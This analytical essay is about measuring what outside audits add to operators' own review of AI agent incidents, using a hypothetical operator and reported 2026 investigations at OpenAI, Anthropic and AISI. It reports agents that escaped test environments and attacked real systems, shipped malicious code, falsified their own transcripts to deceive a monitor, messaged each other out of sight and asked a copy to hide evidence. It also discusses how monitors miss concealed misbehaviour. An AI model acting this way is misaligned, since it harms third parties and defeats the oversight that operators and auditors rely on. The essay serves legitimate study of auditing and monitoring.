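Norvale's reviewers spent about $18,000 worth of time on the old flags, or $2,000 for each of the 9 incidents. Each new incident found by the audit cost ten times as much. An operator with many unread flags should therefore read them before it pays for an audit. But Norvale can read its old flags only once, so the useful comparison is between the audit and the next $240,000 of its own review.

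Norvale can estimate the most it would gain by spending that money on another monitor much like its existing ones. Chang and Zhang show that when searchers are interchangeable, one more will on average add no more new items than each existing searcher found that the others missed. In their example, each of three AI reviewers found 30 acceptable papers that the other two missed, so a fourth would be expected to add at most 30. The limit doesn't apply to a different kind of searcher. This is a good statistical reason to hire an auditor who works differently from the operator, although that auditor won't necessarily find more.

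Norvale could also test the two options directly by dividing the next month's runs at random into halves. It would pay the auditor to search one half and spend the same amount on extra operator review of the other, with regular review continuing in both. If the auditor found 12 new incidents and the extra reviewers found 7, that would be only weak evidence that the auditor is the better choice. When two equally good methods find 19 incidents in all, a gap at least that wide occurs more than a third of the time. Norvale would therefore need several months of results, and should compare severe incidents separately.

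The test would still favour whichever side had already paid its start-up costs. A first audit costs more than a repeat because the auditor has to learn how Norvale's agents and records work. But if the auditor gives Norvale a new scanner that it can run every month, any incidents the scanner later finds should also be credited to the audit.

### When the number of findings falls

Suppose Norvale repeats the comparison six months later on the same number of runs. The operator now finds 20 incidents and the audit finds 15, with 9 found by both, so the number of known incidents has fallen from 52 to 26. Chapman's formula estimates a total of about 33, half the earlier estimate.

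The agents may have stopped half of their circumvention, or they may have circumvented rules as often as before and learned to hide half of it from both searches. The expected counts would be exactly the same in either case. Capture-recapture can't distinguish these explanations, because incidents that neither side can see don't affect it. The overlap would shrink and the estimate would stay high only if the concealment worked against each search separately.

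When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. OpenAI also shared incidents in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR took the discovery of this open misbehaviour as a sign that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. But it said a future model with far fewer visible faults could worry it more, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

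METR's concern is reasonable, but the evidence doesn't fully support its reassurance. A monitor that catches a model cheating openly may still miss one that carefully hides its intentions. The argument would also make both high and low incident counts hard to interpret without separate evidence about detection.

Norvale can collect such evidence by running the current searches on September's transcripts, to check that they still find the old incidents. It can plant incidents in which the agent covers its tracks, for example by restoring a test file after the tests have passed. It can also count how many impossible tasks the agents pass, which doesn't depend on anyone reading transcripts. If the agents pass fewer of these tasks as reviewers find fewer incidents, better behaviour becomes a more likely explanation, unless the agents recognise the tasks as tests. If the agents keep passing while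 reviewers find fewer incidents, concealment is more likely.

All of this depends on records that the agents can't alter. In an October 2026 post, *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record agents' actions as carefully as they protect critical security systems. Norvale could keep copies of files and network logs on machines its agents can't reach, then compare them with the transcripts.

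### What an audit report has to state

Readers can check what an audit added only if the report includes the numbers behind it. The right-hand column shows what Norvale's auditor would write.

| What to state | In Norvale's report |
|---|---|
| Activity and dates | 40,000 logged runs of coding agents, 1–30 September |
| How the lists stayed separate | Audit announced on 1 October; operator's list sealed on 15 October; third party held it until the audit ended |
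| Unit and standard | One run counts once; adjudicators didn't know who found each case; number of disputed cases |
| Findings | 18 by both, 22 by the operator only, 12 by the audit only, each divided by severity and kind |
| Prompted and later findings | 9 of the operator's 40 came from the search before the audit; regular review found 4 of the audit's 12 by 15 December |
| Search methods | Models, instructions and types of record each side used, including any they had in common |
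| Estimate of what both missed | About 14 by capture-recapture, with its interval, and a warning that shared blind spots could raise it |
| Random sample | 3,000 unflagged transcripts, no incidents; readers' detection rate and how the auditor measured it |
| Cost | $240,000 for the audit, the operator's staff time, and the cost per new incident |
| Effects | Explanations corrected, and decisions changed from the operator's written plans |
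| Control over the text | What the operator could remove or block, and what it did remove |

The report should also say who found each incident. METR said that it learned of some of GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour from OpenAI and observed some itself, so readers won't credit METR with finding all of it. It also disclosed that OpenAI had to approve the post and had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information, although METR did not change any conclusion as a result of OpenAI's review.

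An audit report should also include the auditor's mistakes. Lütje lists claims from his earlier analyses of the wiki that did not hold up when rechecked, including the causal argument on which he first based the paper. An auditor who withdraws 3 of 15 new incidents after the operator supplies missing context should publish the 3 along with the other 12, so readers can see how often the auditor's first judgement was wrong.

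## Comparing audits with operator review in the cases of 2026

Norvale and its auditor sealed their lists before comparing them. The published accounts of the 2026 investigations describe no similar step, so nobody can count exactly what each audit added. But the accounts include dates, which often show what the operator knew before outsiders became involved.

### What OpenAI knew before the investigators arrived

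OpenAI had a warning before its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the agents first gained administrator access to one of its internal software repositories on 26 June. By then agents were also using the repository to leave each other messages. On 4 July their heavy use of it caused an outage, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused some evaluations, worked on the weakness that had given agents administrator access, and switched to a fresh copy of the repository on 6 July. Experiments restarted the next day. METR found that agents were leaving each other messages again by the afternoon of 8 July.

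OpenAI noticed a serious problem through its ordinary review a week before the attack, but only after an outage revealed it. The repair didn't stop agents from communicating, and it destroyed evidence because switching to a new copy erased the earlier messages. The investigators later saw only one transcript from before the switch.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. According to Anthropic's summary of the disclosure, several models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached Hugging Face's production systems. The outside investigation can't show whether OpenAI should have noticed sooner, because the agreed scope excluded the company's own investigation and the effectiveness of its safeguards.

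### Three visits and a growing set of transcripts

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, and interviewed nine of its researchers. They could read more material on each visit.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Share of relevant agent activity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Unknown at the time | A draft that drew no confident conclusions |
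| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30%, as later checks showed | A better account of the agents' reasoning, with a warning that important events might be missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% | Most of the published analysis, including the discovery of falsified records |

The investigators measured their own coverage, which few auditors have done. They had a nearly complete copy of the agents' message board, so they could pick messages at random and check whether their transcripts included the agent that wrote each one. On the second visit they checked 15 messages about the attack and traced only 3 to agents in their transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced 6, then repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them. The estimate of roughly 30% coverage comes from this last result, adjusted for agents that the search had missed.

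The first 285 transcripts covered so little because OpenAI's staff had chosen them by searching for signs of known steps in the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face. For the third visit, they instead supplied the transcripts of agents that had used the message board in the relevant week. When the investigators repeated their test with 100 random messages, they could link 99 to an agent in the new set. Total coverage was nearer 90% because many transcripts had gaps or ended early.

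These percentages apply only to the main board between 7 and 13 July. Agents also communicated elsewhere, though METR's scans suggest this was much less common. OpenAI said in a talk at the Black Hat security conference that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, both of which were outside the investigation's scope.

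OpenAI deserves some of the credit for the wider coverage. On 3 August the investigators offered it a choice between supplying broader data and publishing sooner with a clear warning about the gaps. OpenAI chose earlier publication because reconstructing the data would take a long time. Nine days later it shared its own estimate of the gap and invited the investigators back to examine a larger set. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, the published report would have covered less than a third of the activity, and nobody would have known how much was missing.

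### What was new, and to whom

The public learned from the report of 26 August that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A scan of all the transcripts found between three and six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried.

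The finding about motive matters for prevention because hiding the answers would not deter an agent that wants to understand the scorer. But the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the number of messages. An AI model labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack. It classed 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' runs. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully.

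It is much harder to say what was new to OpenAI, because the company was investigating at the same time and its staff answered METR's questions and collected data for it. OpenAI's own report came out on the same day as METR's and drew partly on it. METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims, so agreement between the two reports would not be independent confirmation.

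The falsified records are the finding that OpenAI is most likely to have missed. Its researchers told the investigators that they were scanning the transcripts for severe deception and had so far found nothing notable. On the third visit, the investigators discovered that agents had falsified small parts of their own transcripts. OpenAI might have found this later, or might not have considered it severe. A sealed list of what its staff knew on 29 July would have shown whether they had missed it.

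### Falsified records and unreliable readers

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified entries. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments and were easy to recognise once someone looked. The agents believed that a model would read their transcripts to check for cheating, and they wanted to deceive it, but OpenAI had not set up any such check.

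The falsification shows how much the wording of a search can matter. If falsified transcripts were as common among the first 285 as in the full set, about 20 were already available on the second visit. But the scan for deception on that visit searched for attempts to deceive *humans*, while these agents were trying to deceive a scorer. The investigators noticed the falsification when they followed up a later scan for deception, and only then wrote a question specifically about tampering, which produced the count of 96. That question missed some cases they already knew of, so the true number is probably higher, and the investigators could have missed more skilful falsification altogether.

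The investigators depended on AI agents for most of the reading. Transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens, and even at one million each, one person would need about 65,000 hours to read them all. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, using free credits from OpenAI that METR valued at about $400,000. They produced more than a thousand pages. One agent missed a large part of the data for a draft chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.

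GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case an agent had submitted a malicious code change under a harmless description, and the analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first had overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change. METR found no evidence that its analysis agents lied, but it couldn't rule that out. Using another company's model might have reduced the risk of a shared bias, though OpenAI would presumably have had to let confidential transcripts leave its systems.

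METR ran twelve scans over the full set of transcripts, but its staff didn't have time to read much of the output from the scans for joint projects, team structures and evasion of security checks. The strict standard for operators doesn't count an unread flag as knowledge, and by that standard the investigators didn't know what those scans had found.

In *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026), Semafor's technology editor treats the investigation as a real-world test of whether people could rely on AI to counter a rogue AI, and concludes that AI fell short. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion. METR thinks a competent person with enough time would mostly have avoided the analysis agents' errors, but it also says that a similar investigation in six days would have been impossible without the agents.

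The investigators could read the agents' stated reasons but couldn't test them by rerunning the main model. About 95% of the attacking agents used this internal research model, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident, and the company said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

### The terms and their critics

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions in METR's July proposal for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The list left out the three questions an outsider would most need answered to predict the next incident: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

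OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public version of the report, except the general scope and terms of the investigators' work. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. METR stated that, except where the report said otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions.

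Critics objected that nobody should call a report independent when its subject has this much control over the text and the investigators' future access.

The investigators had acknowledged part of this problem in the report. They wrote that METR depends on good relations with companies, and that they didn't want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They admitted these concerns had affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but stood by their substantive claims.

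That admission is more troubling than the redactions, because readers can see where the report marks a redaction but not where an investigator chose a milder word. Softer wording is less likely to have affected the large numbers than the descriptions of how serious or deceptive the behaviour was. The report is still damaging to OpenAI in many places, so the terms didn't prevent unwelcome findings within the agreed questions.

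### Anthropic's fourth incident

Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts in July, and it discovered a fourth break-in while its staff were collecting material for METR. Both raise the question of how much credit the audit deserves. Irregular, an outside firm, built the tests in which all four incidents happened. Each time, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

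METR's investigators didn't find the fourth incident, so it isn't evidence of how well they search. Anthropic had already thought of this kind of incident, since the July search was meant to find unauthorised internet access. Anyone who compared a complete list of tests with the list of scanned transcripts could have noticed that some were missing.

The audit probably still helped, because preparing for an outsider gave Anthropic's staff a reason to collect the records again after the company had published its count of three incidents. But Anthropic was also conducting its own detailed analysis and might have needed the same transcripts for that. An audit report would most fairly record that the audit prompted the discovery of one incident and that the auditor found none.

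The discovery also led Anthropic to run a wider search of about 481 million transcripts. That search may be more useful than finding the fourth incident, because it also covered training, subagents and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The search found nothing else as severe. This doesn't establish a high detection rate, because a search that detected only half of such incidents would still find all four known ones about 6% of the time.

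Another reason for caution is that Anthropic's new offline monitors, when tested on the old incidents, missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5. The model had uploaded a malicious software package to a public site, and 15 real systems installed it. It wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and its reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed. Claude also did the reading in the wider search. It found the Mythos 5 incident there, but similar reasoning in another incident could have led it to rate that incident as less severe. METR's analysis agents had much the same weakness at OpenAI.

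Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. On 30 July it described them as closer to operational failures and said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September Anthropic withdrew that account and said it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on what Claude had written. It now attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness.

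The company based this conclusion on tests as well as a second reading. It restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change what it did until the evidence became unambiguous. Other copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when they were shown individual results from the run without the earlier context.

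A wrong explanation can affect policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi recalls that the company told Congress the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later backed away from this explanation. Operator review produced the September correction before METR had finished its investigation, although Anthropic's staff knew that outsiders would be checking their work.

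METR's terms at Anthropic were broader than those at OpenAI. The agreement gave METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Employees could share confidential information with METR. METR's November report on the pace of Anthropic's research is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents, as The Indian Express notes in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and doesn't give the investigation's results. This comparison therefore relies on Anthropic's account of its own searches.

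### The UK AI Security Institute as operator

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) normally examines other organisations' models. In July it was the operator, because the agents that misbehaved were running in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 attempts by agents based on seven models to complete a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of these attempts, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

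The misbehaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July a security alert showed data leaving a test machine through a network that hides the origin of traffic. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour. Anthropic, by contrast, had taken months to discover its incidents.

The alert led staff to a single run. They found the unsanctioned actions in the other nine by searching the whole set with automated scans and expert reading. Because there were only 122 runs, people could check much more of the evidence themselves than METR's investigators could at OpenAI, so the count of 19 is more trustworthy than most figures from the larger investigation.

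People outside AISI also limited the damage. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Another member of the public suspected that some code was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI said that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped an agent from succeeding.

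The 19 actions can't provide a reliable rate of misbehaviour. Two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 came from nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about one in five. But one agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind, so the runs influenced each other. AISI had also disabled the developers' safeguards, allowed internet access and, in some runs, given faulty instructions that made the agent believe the task had no legitimate solution.

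In early explanations, Anthropic and AISI both blamed the set-up and the agents' behaviour. In August, Anthropic attributed AISI's incident and its own to failures of operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. AISI cited the set-up and the agent's persistence. It added that some agents had misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended, so the faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation.

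AISI and Anthropic differed on what the agents believed. AISI said it could not yet tell when an agent understood that its actions were real, and described the evidence as mixed. Anthropic's diagnosis of "motivated reasoning" is more definite, and implies that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. However, Anthropic had not yet completed its detailed study of AISI's transcripts, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the company as hoping to learn more about the incident from AISI.

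Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence and no coordination between agents in its four incidents. At AISI, however, an agent running on Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it in public, and an agent left messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. A developer who studied only its own incidents could have concluded that the model doesn't do these things. But AISI's conditions were different, and in Anthropic's incidents Claude may have had no one challenging it and no other agents to contact.

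AISI then began searching its older tests, and by early August it had scanned about 40,000 transcripts containing nearly four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI could show how well the scanner detects such actions by running it on July's 122 transcripts and publishing how many of the 19 known actions it finds.

AISI also planned an independent review by METR. That would make METR the outside investigator of incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. It could compare them better than anyone else, but its methods could miss the same kinds of problem in all three investigations.

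### Reading a report and working on site

METR's other work that autumn shows how much an auditor's access can vary.

| Work and publication date | What the evaluators used | The company's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report, 20 October | The internal version of the report | Anthropic could block publication or redact; it made no redactions |
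| Pilot with Redwood Research at OpenAI, 22 October | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | OpenAI kept the full report and could redact the public summary; the evaluators couldn't independently disclose redactions |
| Review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's Risk Report, 5 November | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact; METR could disclose this and say whether its findings depended on the missing material |

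Jurkovic and colleagues called their October review relatively lightweight. They had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced its new access for evaluators, and METR expected different terms in future. The section they reviewed bases its case on eight claims, including that unnoticed severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely in the models it covers. A reader can check whether the evidence in the document supports such a claim, but not whether the document leaves something out.

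Part of the support for the claim comes from Anthropic's own tests of its models. In September the company admitted that its pre-release audits had given it no warning of misalignment as severe as that of Mythos 5. It had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that had no legitimate solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. A reviewer with only the report could ask whether the tests were broad enough, but couldn't run the missing test.

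The pilot at OpenAI ran from 21 July to 11 August, overlapping with the Hugging Face investigation. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. They were accompanied by OpenAI staff and used company devices that never left the building. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. They also found a possible way for coding agents to get round security limits and act with their users' full permissions.

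The pilot examined safeguards, which the Hugging Face investigators had agreed not to assess. It found weaknesses, but the account in The Straits Times doesn't say that any agent had exploited them or connect them with the July attack. Weaknesses shouldn't be counted as incidents, but finding one can be more useful than finding another past incident, because the operator can fix the weakness before an agent exploits it.

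The evaluators assessed OpenAI's monitoring as it stood up to 21 July. OpenAI was already expanding it, so its engineers might have found some of the flaws themselves. OpenAI later said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. The public received only a broad summary of the 61 pages of findings given to OpenAI, so outsiders can't check how serious the flaws were or whether the repairs were sufficient.

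METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) suggests that wide access also helps when auditors review a written report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The disagreement was about research capability rather than agent behaviour, but METR could base its view on much more than the company's own argument.

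These engagements don't show how much of the difference came from access. The evaluators looked at different companies and asked different questions, and a search for flaws in software will turn up more flaws than a review of an argument. A METR researcher working on site at Anthropic had also found weaknesses earlier in the year by fooling the monitors. For a fairer comparison, a company could have one team review only its written account of a monitoring system and submit findings before a second team examined the system itself. The comparison would show which serious flaws only the second team found.
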